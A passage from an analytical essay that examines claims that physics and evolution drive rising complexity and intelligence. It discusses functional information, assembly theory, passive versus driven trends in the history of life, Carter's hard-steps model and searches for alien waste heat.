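If each founding cell of the same two strains instead gets its own droplet with 100 units of sugar, fast cells can't take the sugar that thrifty cells save. Once both strains have finished their sugar, the fast droplet holds 101 cells and the thrifty one holds 301. If an experimenter mixes them and puts single cells from the mixture into new droplets, about 75 per cent of the founders will be thrifty in the second round and about 90 per cent in the third.

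Herwig Bachmann and colleagues did such an experiment in 2013 with the milk bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*, growing it in tiny drops of water suspended in oil. A mutant that grew more slowly but produced more cells from its food took over. In an ordinary shared culture, selection favours the faster type.

Thrift can also win in a shared environment if food is always scarce. Ecologists often describe growth by the formula g = μF/(K + F), where F is the concentration of food, μ is the fastest possible growth rate, and K is the concentration at which growth reaches half that rate. If a steady outflow removes organisms at a rate d, a species can only just maintain itself when the food concentration is

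F* = Kd / (μ − d).

The species with the lowest F* wins because it keeps food at a level too low for the others to survive. If d is 0.1 per hour, a species with μ = 1 per hour and K = 10 has an F* of 1.1, while a species with μ = 0.5 per hour and K = 1 has an F* of 0.25. The second species grows half as fast when food is plentiful, but it drives the first extinct.

Energy use also varies among animals. Desert mammals use less energy than other mammals of their size, and black bears cut their energy use drastically when they hibernate. Cold-blooded animals use far less energy per kilogram than mammals and birds, yet invertebrates alone make up more than 95 per cent of animal species. Chaisson himself calls cold-blooded animals quite successful in their own domains. High energy use is an advantage where energy is plentiful and the fastest organisms get most of it, as in Lenski's flasks, but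 it is a handicap in a desert. A successionist who cites the maximum power principle therefore has to show that future conditions will favour high energy use, as the flasks did.

### Choosing the milestones

Ray Kurzweil's case for accelerating progress also depends on which milestones are plotted. *The Singularity Is Near* uses the 28 milestones that Modis compiled from 13 sources, along with other trends, to argue that change is speeding up towards a technological singularity, when machine intelligence transforms the world faster than people can follow. But Modis concluded from the same list that complexity is about to decline.

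The list reflects a human point of view. Nineteen of the 28 milestones concern apes, early humans or human civilisation, including the appearance of the first orangutans. Modis treats all the milestones as equally important, so the first orangutans count as much as the Big Bang. A list that covered the evolution of insects or fungi in as much detail would have many more entries from hundreds of millions of years ago and fewer from the last few million.

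History can seem to accelerate even if it hasn't, because we remember the recent past in more detail. Modis has raised this objection himself. Suppose a historian lists one event from 1,024 years ago, one from 512, one from 256, and so on down to last year. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so history appears to speed up without limit as it approaches the present. A historian in 1500 who picked events the same way would have drawn the same curve and put the singularity at about 1500.

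Another oddity of the scoring method is that the complexity a milestone contributes depends on how soon the next one follows. Modis had expected the milestone after the internet in 2033, but later decided that the milestone was AI, in 2023. Counting from 1995, this shortened the gap from 38 years to 28 and raised the internet's contribution by about a third, although nothing about the internet's first decades had changed.

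Adding a single milestone can even change whether the list looks more like Kurzweil's curve or Modis's. In the original list, the last four milestones before AI date from about 1777 (the industrial revolution), 1900 (modern physics, electricity and cars), 1950 (the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA) and 1995 (the internet). The gaps are 123, 50 and 45 years, so the acceleration nearly stops at the end, as it should if complexity is reaching a peak. But if the list includes the personal computer, which went on sale to the general public in 1977, the gaps become 123, 50, 27 and 18 years, and the acceleration continues.

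## Is there a law of increasing functional information?

Toasters score highly on Chaisson's measure because it counts the energy that flows through a thing, whatever that energy achieves. A rival proposal measures what things do. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) argue that the known laws of physics do not adequately describe the growth of order in stars, minerals and living things. They propose an additional "law of increasing functional information". Two of the nine authors, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen, both of the Carnegie Institution for Science, have since made the case in a popular book, *Time's Second Arrow* (2026).

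Such a law would support the complexity version of premise 1, but the support would not come from thermodynamics. Wong and colleagues write that the law must be consistent with the second law but may not follow from it. In the GBH podcast interview *A Missing Law of Nature with Bob Hazen and Mike Wong*, Hazen explained the difference between entropy and function with a coffee mug that has a hole in it. A dab of glue gives off the same heat and adds the same entropy as it sets, whether it lands on the hole or beside it, but the mug holds coffee only if the glue lands on the hole.

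In *This New Theory Upends 150 Years of Established Science*, a summary of their book, Wong and Hazen regard rising entropy as a consequence of evolution rather than its cause. A successionist who adopts their law therefore has to give up Verdon's claim that progress is rooted in the second law of thermodynamics.

### The three conditions and three kinds of selection

The proposed law applies to any system that meets three conditions:

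1. The system has many interacting components, which could combine in a vast number of ways.
2. Some process keeps producing different combinations.
3. Selection favours combinations that perform some function.

In such a system, functional information should increase. In a star, for example, fusion recombines protons and neutrons, and stable nuclei last. On a young planet, heat, pressure and water recombine the chemical elements, and stable minerals last. In living things, mutation and sex produce new combinations of genes, and natural selection keeps those that help their carriers survive and reproduce. Hazen and Wong regard Darwin's theory as a special case of their own.

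"Function" has a very broad meaning here. The function of a mineral, Hazen says, is simply not to fall apart. Wong and colleagues trace all functions back to three kinds of selection:

- **Static persistence** means staying the same for a long time. Diamond is not the most stable form of carbon at the Earth's surface, but a high energy barrier stops it from turning into graphite. Without such barriers, matter would run straight down to equilibrium and form nothing on the way.
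- **Dynamic persistence** is found in stars, hurricanes and organisms, whose matter keeps changing while a process carries on. All such processes dissipate free energy. Feedback can prolong them, as when a fire heats the wood next to it, and so can information, as when an animal remembers where it found food.
- **Novelty generation** means inventing new functions. Wong and colleagues argue that selection favours systems that can keep doing this, because new functions such as flight open up new ways to survive.

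Novelty generation matters most to successionists, because intelligence could be a very fast form of it. It is also the most doubtful of the three. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so in steady conditions natural selection tends to favour accurate copying. Wong gave the example in the podcast that bacteria mutate faster under stress, which suggests that novelty is useful only in some conditions.

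### How to calculate functional information

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003 as a way to describe molecules such as RNA. Its formula is

I(E) = −log<sub>2</sub> F(E),

where E is a level of performance at some chosen function and F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. The result is in bits. Each additional bit means that half as many configurations are good enough.

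RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, so there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten letters. Suppose 100 of them bind to a target molecule well enough for some purpose. That is about 1 in 10,486, so the functional information is 13.4 bits. The table shows how functional information changes with the task, using invented numbers of successful sequences.

| Task | Sequences that can do it | Functional information |
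|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 1,048,576 | 0 bits |
| Bind the target weakly | 10,000 | 6.7 bits |
| Bind the target well enough | 100 | 13.4 bits |
| Bind the target as well as the best sequence | 1 | 20 bits |
| Speed up a certain reaction | 5,000 | 7.7 bits |
| Something no ten-letter sequence can do | 0 | Undefined |

One molecule could bind the target well and also speed up the reaction. It would then have 13.4 bits for one function and 7.7 for the other.

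A system can grow larger without gaining functional information. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, illustrate this with messages to a fire department. They estimate that about 1,000 ten-letter strings, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring a fire engine to roughly the right place. Since there are 26<sup>10</sup> possible strings, such a message has about 37 bits of functional information. But once a message gives the full address, which takes about 20 letters, adding more letters doesn't make it work any better.

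### Evidence from RNA and computer programs

The clearest measurements of functional information come from Szostak's field. Researchers start with up to 10<sup>16</sup> random RNA strands in a test tube coated with a target molecule. They recover the few strands that stick, copy them with mutations, and repeat this several times. The recovered strands bind better after each round, so their functional information rises.

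James Carothers, Szostak and colleagues studied RNA that binds GTP, a small molecule that cells use for energy and signaling. They found 11 distinct classes of such RNA. Binding ten times as strongly required about ten more bits of information, which means such sequences were about a thousand times as rare.

These experiments show that functional information can be estimated for short molecules, and that it rises when selection is strong. They cannot show how often the third condition holds in nature, because the experimenters chose the target and kept the molecules that succeeded. They also suggest that improvements become harder to find. If the same relation held for stronger binding, binding a hundred times as strongly would require sequences a million times as rare. A pool of 10<sup>16</sup> random strands would contain, on average, about one with 53 bits of functional information for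 a given function.

The 2007 paper also reports a computer study that used Avida, a program in which small pieces of code can copy themselves, mutate and compete. Hazen and colleagues generated 10 million random programs and recorded what each could do. About one in a thousand could perform at least one logical or arithmetical operation. Fewer programs qualified as the required performance rose, with sudden drops at some levels, probably because one type of solution had reached its limit. Nothing evolved in this study, although Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex*, a 2025 report on the proposed law, describes it as a simulation of evolving algorithms whose functional information rose over time. The results show how rare good programs are, but they are not evidence of such a rise.

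Experiments with digital organisms that do evolve are more relevant. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) defines a genome's complexity as the amount of information it stores about its environment, and argues that natural selection forces this amount to rise as long as the environment stays fixed. If the environment changes, the stored information can become useless. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) reports strong selection for such information in digital organisms, but notes that, judging by past extinctions, information may not always have increased in the history of life.

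### Evidence from minerals

Hazen's work on minerals is the main attempt to measure a rise in functional information in nature. Hazen and Wong (2024), in *Open-ended versus bounded evolution*, compare the minerals that existed at successive stages of the Earth's history with those that the available elements could in principle have formed. The first minerals condensed around ageing stars. There were about 25 of them, made from about 15 elements. The Earth now has more than 6,000, made from many more elements.

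Functional information rose at every stage because the fraction of possible minerals that actually formed shrank. The number of actual minerals grew, which by itself would have lowered functional information, but each new element can combine with all the others, so the number of possible minerals grew much faster. According to Hazen, functional information is now levelling off at about 150 bits.

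This rise doesn't require any mineral to have become more durable. Quartz is no more durable today than it was billions of years ago. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that functional information can rise either because performance improves or because the range of possibilities grows. In the mineral data, most of the rise comes from the growing range of possibilities. The size of that range also depends on how researchers count the possibilities, as a highly simplified calculation shows. Suppose that every mineral is just a different set of elements, and that the number of available elements grows from 15 to 60 while the number of minerals grows from 25 to 6,000.

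| What counts as a possible mineral | Functional information at the start | Functional information at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of three elements | 4.2 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Any set of five elements | 6.9 bits | 9.8 bits |

The same history shows a fall under one way of counting and a rise under the other. Hazen and Wong's method is more realistic because it also includes the proportions of elements in each chemical formula. Their result may well be right for minerals, but it measures growing variety in the ingredients at least as much as selection.

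The levelling off makes it harder to argue that the drive has no limit. Hazen suspects that life differs from minerals and can keep gaining functional information indefinitely, but in the podcast he called this "just a fun idea" and a hypothesis. Wong added that life may look unlimited only because it has had time to try just a small part of organic chemistry.

### Whose function?

Functional information is always defined for a particular function, which anyone calculating it has to specify. Wong and Hazen readily accept this. A mug has a lot of functional information as a coffee cup. It has less as a paperweight, because many more arrangements of its atoms would hold down paper, and very little as a fly swatter. When the podcast's host, the astrophysicist Hakeem Oluseyi, asked whether a forest or a burning forest has more, Wong replied that it depends on the function. If the function is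 to release heat quickly, the burning forest must score at least as high as the intact one.

The authors reply that a quantity can depend on context without being a matter of opinion. In Nautilus' *Time Brings Order to the Universe*, a 2026 interview, Hazen says that scientists should describe nature as it is, even if some of its quantities depend on the environment. He adds that a mineral that lasts a billion years does so whether or not anyone is looking. This is a good answer where nature does the selecting, because the function is then persistence or reproduction. It works less well for music, apple pies and cities, which the authors also count as evolving systems. In the summary of their book, they concede that selecting for things that "work" involves "a subjective decision".

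Even where the function is objective, the universe does not accumulate a single total of functional information. A lineage of cave fish can gain functional information for finding food in the dark while losing it for sight. Anyone who claims that evolution raises functional information overall would have to decide which functions to count and how to weigh them.

### Can anyone test it?

Nobody can calculate functional information for most real things, because that would require knowing every possible configuration and how well each one performs. An RNA strand of just 100 letters has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences. Hazen told Quanta Magazine that the calculation is impossible for most physical objects even in principle, and that it can't be done for even a single living cell.

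He compared this to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions are also too complicated to calculate, although engineers can still navigate spacecraft through it. The comparison understates the difficulty with his proposal. Computers can use Newton's laws to approximate the asteroids' paths, and astronomers can check the results, but nobody knows even roughly what fraction of the possible arrangements of a cell's molecules would be alive.

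Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University who works on a rival theory, told Quanta that she could not say whether the law is right or wrong, because "there is no way to test it objectively". She asked what an experiment would look for and how researchers would control it.

Wong and colleagues propose a test on Saturn's moon Titan, which has a methane-rich atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up the methane, releasing hydrogen and producing compounds such as acetylene. They speculate that acetylene on the surface might form graphene, a sheet of carbon that can store hydrogen. The hydrogen could then help make new methane, helping the cycle continue. NASA's Dragonfly mission, due to reach Titan in the 2030s, could look for graphene. Finding it would be interesting, but not finding it would not refute the law, because defenders could conclude that selection on Titan is too weak. The original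 paper already describes selection in Titan's atmosphere as weak.

Hazen describes a more successful prediction, that living things should make large amounts of a few useful molecules, while lifeless chemistry should make small amounts of many. His team has used this difference to distinguish biological samples from carbon-rich meteorites, even when only fragments of the molecules remain. The method is useful, but we would expect the same difference from ordinary natural selection, since cells make the molecules they need.

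He also says that a system growing more complex without many components, new combinations and selection would count against the law. The theory could fail this test, but the risk is small because its definition of selection is so broad. He doesn't see a loss of complexity as a problem for the law. If a dying Sun reduced the Earth's minerals from 6,000 to 300, he would say that the environment had changed and that "it's a new system". The same reasoning could be used to dismiss almost any loss of complexity.

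### Is it true by definition?

In the RNA experiments, researchers keep the strands that bind best, so the survivors bind better on average. Strands that bind better are rarer, so by the formula they have more functional information. Neither step needs a new law of nature. Hazen himself told Oluseyi that the increase is "just an absolute consequence" of the three conditions.

The proposal still makes the factual claim that stars, minerals, organisms and technologies all meet those conditions. But established theories already explain which configurations last in each case. Nuclear physics explains why iron nuclei are stable, chemistry explains why quartz is, and natural selection explains why eyes work. The new law describes all of these cases in the same terms, but it is unclear what it adds to any of the existing explanations.

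Real selection can also fail. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), Michael Lynch, a biologist at Arizona State University, attacks the proposal from evolutionary genetics. He stresses that evolution depends on mutation and random drift as well as selection. Drift is change in gene frequencies caused by chance, such as which individuals happen to have more offspring. An advantage of one part in 100,000 can decide which variant prevails in a population of 100 million, but chance overwhelms it in a population of 1,000. A small population can therefore lose a useful gene although selection favours it. The law has exceptions if "selection" includes such cases, and it can hardly be wrong if "selection" means only selection that succeeds.

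Lynch goes further and argues that much of the complexity of animals and plants arose because selection on their ancestors was weak. One route begins when a cell accidentally copies a gene that does two jobs. Each copy then loses the ability to do a different one of those jobs, so the organism needs both genes to do what one did before. It has more parts but no new abilities, and Lynch asks how functional information is supposed to relate to the number of genes. He also notes that plant and animal cells have more complicated machinery for making proteins than bacteria do, but don't make proteins faster or more accurately.

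The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes Lynch's paper at length in a blog post, *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025). Coyne adds the example of tapeworms, which lost their digestive system and many of their senses as they adapted to life inside other animals. But he disagrees with Lynch's claim that only a few lineages have grown more complex, and thinks most multicellular organisms have.

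Tapeworms refute the idea that selection always adds parts, but Wong and colleagues do not claim that it does. They write that functions can decline when selection no longer maintains them, and that selection for a small genome can remove functions while improving the one that matters. Root-Bernstein (2024) objected in a letter titled *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that rising complexity leaves room for simple things to remain widespread. This makes the law easier to defend and less useful to a successionist, because it guarantees nothing about any particular lineage. (The history of life shows how often lineages have grown more complex, which is a separate matter from the law.)

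The law also doesn't specify how fast functional information increases. Functional information can stop rising when one of the law's conditions no longer holds and, unlike the entropy of an isolated system, it can fall. Wong and colleagues mention frozen planets and mass extinctions as examples. In the podcast, Wong agreed that the law applies locally, to particular systems, and said it would fail in the distant future, when no free energy remains to produce new combinations.

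### Assembly theory

Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin proposed a different measure, the assembly index, which is the smallest number of steps needed to build an object from its basic parts when earlier products can be reused. For example, BANANA takes four steps: join N and A, join two copies of NA, join B and A, and join BA to NANA. A word of six different letters, such as PLANET, takes five. In assembly theory, large numbers of identical objects with a high index are a sign of selection, because chance alone would rarely make the same complicated thing many times. The index doesn't require choosing a function, and chemists can estimate it for a molecule in the laboratory. But Lynch objects that the theory confuses the processes that produce new objects with the selection that later spreads or removes them. Abicumaran Uthamacumaran and colleagues argued that ordinary data-compression methods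 can separate living from non-living samples at least as well. In *Assembly Theory*, an essay on the dispute, an evolutionary biologist writes that many colleagues reacted with more outrage than argument, and that the theory is "intriguing and worth considering" as a simple model of how parts combine. Even if the index is a good measure of how much construction an object needed, that doesn't imply that the index must keep rising.

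### The book's reception, and what its authors say about AI

Other researchers have taken up functional information. Stuart Kauffman, a theorist of complex systems, told Quanta that the group had "made these questions legitimate". Cancer specialists have used selection for function to describe how tumours change, and *Biological arrow of time* (2024) draws on the law in its account of how living systems develop. This suggests that the framework is useful for description, which is easier to establish than a law of nature.

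Reviewers disagreed about *Time's Second Arrow*. Kirkus Reviews called it "paradigm-shifting", though its reviewer mostly retells the idea and says little about the evidence. Publishers Weekly (2026) found it "appealing but underwhelming". Its reviewer wrote that the authors expect any natural law to explain and predict, but struggle to show that theirs does.

Wong and Hazen list AI as an evolving system, alongside rainforests and cities. Hazen told Oluseyi that evolution once had to build each new configuration to test it, that human minds can imagine configurations instead, and that computers can try out millions every second. Wong said AI can generate novelty "at an unprecedented rate". But he explained the spread of AI by its usefulness to people, and called AI systems "tools that we use". Neither concludes that AI will or should replace humans. The 2023 paper suggests that people's ability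 to learn and to find new ways of living together may allow humanity to last.

Their statements about values are less consistent. In Pioneer Works' extract from the book *Time's Second Arrow*, they describe cosmic evolution as the work of "a universal imperative", which is similar to Verdon's language. Yet Hazen told Nautilus that the mechanism operates "without any direction, without any purpose, without any end point in mind". He compares it to gravity, which made stars and planets possible without having them as its purpose.

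The extract also calls the proposal "a law of hope", because it leaves people some freedom to choose their path. Wong and Hazen write in the book's summary that understanding evolution gives people the agency to influence it and select the most promising futures. They say that smiling at someone or helping the elderly increases order and functional information. That is true only if human happiness is the function being measured. Someone who cared about computing power could use the same formula to recommend covering the planet with data centres.

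## Does the history of life show a drive towards complexity and intelligence?

For at least the first billion years of life on Earth, every organism was a single cell without a nucleus. In 2009 Jonathan Payne and colleagues compiled the largest known fossils from each period and found that the volume of the largest organisms had grown by a factor of about 10<sup>16</sup> over 3.5 billion years. Most of this growth came in two jumps. The first, about 1.9 billion years ago, came with eukaryotic cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus. The second, between about 600 and 450 million years ago, came with large multicellular organisms.

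Life has also added levels of organisation. Eukaryotic cells probably arose when one microbe began living inside another. Cells later combined into bodies, and some bodies combined into colonies, such as the Portuguese man o' war. The physicist Paul Davies, quoted in *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, concludes that the tree of life always "points upwards".

A successionist could cite this record to support premise 1 without mentioning physics. But the maximum can rise even if nothing pushes lineages upwards.

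### A random walk beside a wall

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of life to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard steps in either direction equally often, but always ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other way. Life also began near a limit, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live independently, so random change could lead mainly to greater complexity. This is a passive trend, in which average or maximum complexity rises because lineages spread out at random from a lower limit. In a driven trend, most lineages are biased towards greater complexity.

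Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the wall, with a complexity of zero. At each step, a lineage moves up or down by one unit with equal probability, but a lineage at the wall stays there instead of moving down. After n steps, the average complexity is about √(2n/π), which is 80 after 10,000 steps. By then, about one lineage in 1,000 is above 329, so the highest is usually near 330. The table compares this with a slightly biased walk, in which 51 per cent of steps go up and 49 per cent down.

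| After 10,000 steps | No bias | Slight upward bias |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | 80 | 225 |
| Highest of 1,000 lineages | About 330 | About 520 |
| Commonest position | At the wall | About 220 |
| Lineages fewer than ten steps from the wall | About 80 | About 2 |

The average and the maximum rise in both cases, so neither can show whether there is a bias. Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, developed tests that can. One measures the minimum, which should rise in a driven trend as even the simplest lineages move away from the wall. Another compares descendants with their ancestors, because descendants in a driven trend should gain complexity more often than they lose it. According to *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, McShea recommends making this comparison only among lineages of above-average complexity, because the wall prevents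 losses among the simplest lineages.

The subclade test examines a smaller group of related species that lies far from the wall. This group should also have a long upper tail if a bias works everywhere, but it should spread about equally in both directions if the wall alone causes the trend.

The trend across life as a whole looks passive by the first test. Bacteria are still everywhere and vastly outnumber all other organisms, as we would expect from an unbiased walk. This isn't conclusive, because even in a driven trend some lineages can stay near the wall and others can evolve back towards it. Comparing ancestors with descendants is more informative, but it requires a measure of complexity and a reliable family tree, so biologists have mostly done it for particular groups.

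### Backbones, limbs and genomes

In the 1990s McShea compared various mammals with their ancestors, measuring how much the vertebrae within each backbone differed from one another. A fish's vertebrae are all rather similar, while a mammal has distinct ones for the neck, chest and lower back. McShea found no general tendency, in the mammal lineages he studied, for descendants to have more differentiated backbones than their ancestors. Gould emphasized this result because backbones had seemed a likely place to find a drive towards complexity.

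Later studies with more species and newer methods contradict it. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* covered 1,136 living species and measured complexity by how evenly the vertebrae are divided among regions of the backbone. It found a sustained trend towards greater complexity, and lineages that were already complex tended to become more so. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* used fossils of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both the drunkard's walk and a steady long-term drive. In the best-fitting models, complexity fluctuates around one level and occasionally shifts to a new one.

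Other groups also show driven trends. Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues reported in 2008 that many separate lineages of crustaceans had evolved more specialised sets of limbs. The cyanobacteria study found a bias towards more complex DNA sequences in a group of microbes that is billions of years old. For body size, Noel Heim and colleagues found in 2015 that the average volume of marine animals had grown about 150-fold over 540 million years, more than random drift from a small starting size would produce. This happened mainly because groups with large bodies produced more new kinds of animal, not because each lineage kept growing.

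Gould's claim that passive spread explains everything is therefore too strong. But each driven trend involves one feature in one group and may have its own cause. A swimming crustacean benefits from having some limbs for feeding and others for movement, but that is no reason to expect its distant relatives to evolve larger brains. A universal drive should appear in most groups and most features, and biologists have not shown that it does.

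### Lineages that became simpler

Maureen O'Malley, Jeremy Wideman and Iñaki Ruiz-Trillo argued in 2016 that biologists had paid too little attention to lineages that lose complexity. Yeasts, for example, evolved from fungi that grew as networks of many cells, and several lineages separately went back to living mostly as single cells. Baker's yeast benefits a lot from this because a single cell can grow and divide quickly in sugary liquid.

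Parasites often evolve to become simpler, because the host supplies much of what they need. Microsporidia, relatives of fungi that live inside the cells of animals, have lost the ability to produce most of their own energy. One species has only about 2,000 genes, fewer than half as many as *E. coli*, though it descends from much more complex eukaryotic cells. Myxozoans descend from relatives of jellyfish, but many consist of only a few cells for part of their lives.

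Free-living organisms simplify too. *Prochlorococcus*, probably the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth, has a much smaller genome than most other cyanobacteria, which suits it to nutrient-poor ocean water. It belongs to the group in which the cyanobacteria study found a drive towards complex genomes, so such a drive can have large exceptions. Yuri Wolf and Eugene Koonin argued in 2013 that genomes usually shrink, with short bursts of growth between long periods of loss.

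These losses don't refute a statistical bias upwards, since 49 per cent of the steps in the biased walk described above go down. A successionist needs to show only that gains outweigh losses in the long run, but that means counting both, and lost parts are easy to miss. For example, a biologist who saw only living yeasts, without a family tree, would probably take them for a primitive form of life.

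### The zero-force law

McShea himself later made the strongest case for a general bias towards greater complexity. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed the zero-force evolutionary law. As *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution* explains, the law holds that diversity and complexity increase on average in any evolving system when natural selection, other forces and constraints are absent. "Complexity" here means only the number of kinds of parts in an organism, or how much its parts differ. "Diversity" means the same thing at the next level up, for example among the individuals in a population.

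McShea and Brandon give the example of a new picket fence, whose pickets are all alike. Over the years one picket loses some paint, another cracks and a third grows moss. The pickets become less alike without design or selection, because separate accidents happen to each.

The same can happen to the parts of an animal. Suppose an animal's two legs start at the same length, and each random mutation makes one leg a unit longer or shorter, independently of the other. After 100 mutations to each leg, their lengths differ by about 11 units on average, and after 400 by about 23. Some mutations bring the lengths closer together, but in an animal with many parts, the overall differences between them grow in nearly every lineage unless something opposes the change. This would be a real drive that works even far from the wall. It would not depend on a cosmic purpose or on organisms that use more energy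 winning out.

Fruit flies provide some evidence for the law. Laboratories keep many mutant strains that would soon die out in the wild, so these strains roughly show what happens when selection is weak. Leonore Fleming and McShea compared such mutants with normal flies in 2013 and found that the mutants were more complex on average. The parts that can change with little harm to the fly differed most, as the law predicts.

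However, selection and constraints are almost never absent. A running animal with legs of different lengths would soon fall behind, so selection keeps leg lengths equal. *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity* notes that McShea and Brandon accept this, and describes their law as a null model, which predicts what would happen without selection and constraints. It resembles Newton's first law, under which a moving object keeps moving unless a force acts on it, though on Earth friction stops most moving objects.

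The law also concerns what McShea and Brandon call "pure complexity", which is defined without regard to function. A bicycle whose spokes have each rusted differently is more complex in this sense than a new one, though it works less well. A mutation that disrupts one area of an animal's brain might likewise make the brain more complex and the animal less intelligent. Intelligence requires many parts to work together, and without selection to preserve that arrangement, random differences among the parts would tend to destroy it. So even if the zero-force law is true and very strong, the rise in complexity it predicts would support premise 1 but not premise 2.

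Biologists have other explanations for the rise in maximum complexity. In one, harmless mutations make parts depend on each other until the organism can't lose any of them, much like the duplicated genes that Lynch describes. In others, selection favours a division of labour among parts. *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* describes these competing explanations and finds no consensus. It also argues that there is a general bias towards simple forms, and says this is consistent with a rising maximum.

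### Do brains tend to grow?

Human ancestors of about 3 million years ago had brains of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, and modern human brains average about 1,350. Premise 2 would be well supported if the rest of the animal kingdom had followed the same path more slowly. But when Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar compared brain size with body size in 511 living and extinct mammal species in 2010, they found that relative brain size had increased quickly in some groups and hardly at all in others. It rose in the dog family, for example, but not in the cat family. The trend tended to be stronger in mammals with more stable social groups, so brain growth may be a response to social life.

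Brain size can also lag behind body size for a long time. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found in 2022 that the relative brain size of placental mammals fell at first after the extinction of the large dinosaurs, because bodies grew faster than brains. It started to rise in several groups only about 10 million years later. Large brains need a lot of energy, so they spread only where the benefits of better behaviour outweigh the need for extra food. Bigger brains also don't guarantee greater intelligence, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's.

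Gould and the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed about what would happen if evolution started again. Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that history depends on countless accidents, so a second run would be very unlikely to produce anything like humans. Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that the same solutions evolve repeatedly. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times. Intelligent behaviour also appears in distantly related animals. Crows make tools, although their last common ancestor with apes lived more than 300 million years ago, and octopuses solve problems with a nervous system that evolved almost entirely separately from ours.

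Conway Morris is right that some kinds of intelligence evolve repeatedly. This is the best evidence for premise 2 in the history of life, and it doesn't depend on anyone's measure of complexity. But the argument from physics requires intelligence that builds technology, because intelligence like a crow's isn't enough to produce AI. Charles Lineweaver pointed out in 2008 that continents that drifted apart are something like separate runs of evolution. Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand were isolated for tens of millions of years and never produced a technological species. Monkeys reached South America more than 30 million years ago, and some capuchins there now crack nuts with stones, but no South American monkey ever learned to make fire. These places are small samples and their animals share a long history with the rest of the world, so this evidence counts only moderately against Conway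 Morris.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence like ours is extremely rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains his reasoning and then challenges it. Humans appeared when the Earth was roughly 5 billion years old, about halfway through the 10 billion years for which the Sun burns steadily. Carter saw no link between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun, so he asked why the time humans took to appear should be so similar to the Sun's lifetime.

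If evolution usually needed much less than 10 billion years to produce intelligence, it should have done so on a much younger Earth. If it usually needed about 10 billion years, the match with the Sun's lifetime would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter preferred to think that it usually needs far longer. Most stars would then burn out before intelligence evolved on their planets. On the few planets where it evolved in time, it would probably appear late in the star's life.

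Carter attributed the delay to hard steps, which are necessary for intelligence but unlikely to happen in the time available. Suppose there are two such steps, each taking 100 billion years on average. About one planet in 200 would complete both within 10 billion years. With five such steps, the figure is about one in 13 million. Planets that complete all n hard steps do so, on average, after n/(n + 1) of the available time, which is two-thirds for two steps and five-sixths for five.

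Carter thought there were only one or two hard steps, because half the Sun's steady life remains. But later climate models suggest that the Earth will become too hot for plants, or its air too poor in carbon dioxide, in about 1 to 1.9 billion years. If so, humans appeared about 70 to 80 per cent of the way through the habitable period, which fits a larger number of hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and are fairly even, as the model predicts. If Carter is right, premise 2 is badly wrong, because nearly every planet could receive sunlight for billions of years without producing intelligent life.

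Mills and colleagues question whether these steps were hard. The main evidence that they were is that each seems to have happened only once, but one other explanation is that rival lineages took the same step and died out. Most algae and all land plants, for example, inherited their photosynthesis from one ancient merger between a cell and a cyanobacterium. Biologists long thought this was the only such merger, until they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired a photosynthetic partner in the same way between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if a similar group had died out a billion years ago, we would not know it had existed.

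The first lineage to succeed can also prevent others from succeeding. Oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life had begun, and existing microbes would probably eat any new life that started today. Our species may have done something similar by driving other human species to extinction. Mills and colleagues also doubt that geologists could reliably recognise traces of an industrial civilisation that existed tens of millions of years ago.

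Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow development of the planet. Large, active animals need oxygen, which took billions of years to build up in the air. If each step had to wait for suitable conditions and then followed fairly quickly, the timing gives no reason to think that intelligence is rare. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, but they say their alternative can be tested, for example by looking for signs of oxygen and complex life on planets around other stars.

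This alternative helps a successionist more than anything else in the debate about hard steps, because it allows intelligence to be a probable result of evolution on a planet like the Earth. But it doesn't supply a thermodynamic drive, since sunlight was plentiful throughout the Earth's history, while the steps depended on oxygen, climate and ecology. The Earth's history alone also can't settle how probable intelligence is, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where it evolved.

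### Looking for waste heat

If Verdon is right that physics strongly favours intelligence that gathers ever more energy, some other civilisation should have done so long ago. Most of the energy it used would eventually turn into heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for this heat around stars that a civilisation had surrounded with energy collectors, now called Dyson spheres. A Dyson sphere could be a swarm of solar panels rather than a solid shell. Collectors at about room temperature would absorb starlight and glow in the infrared.

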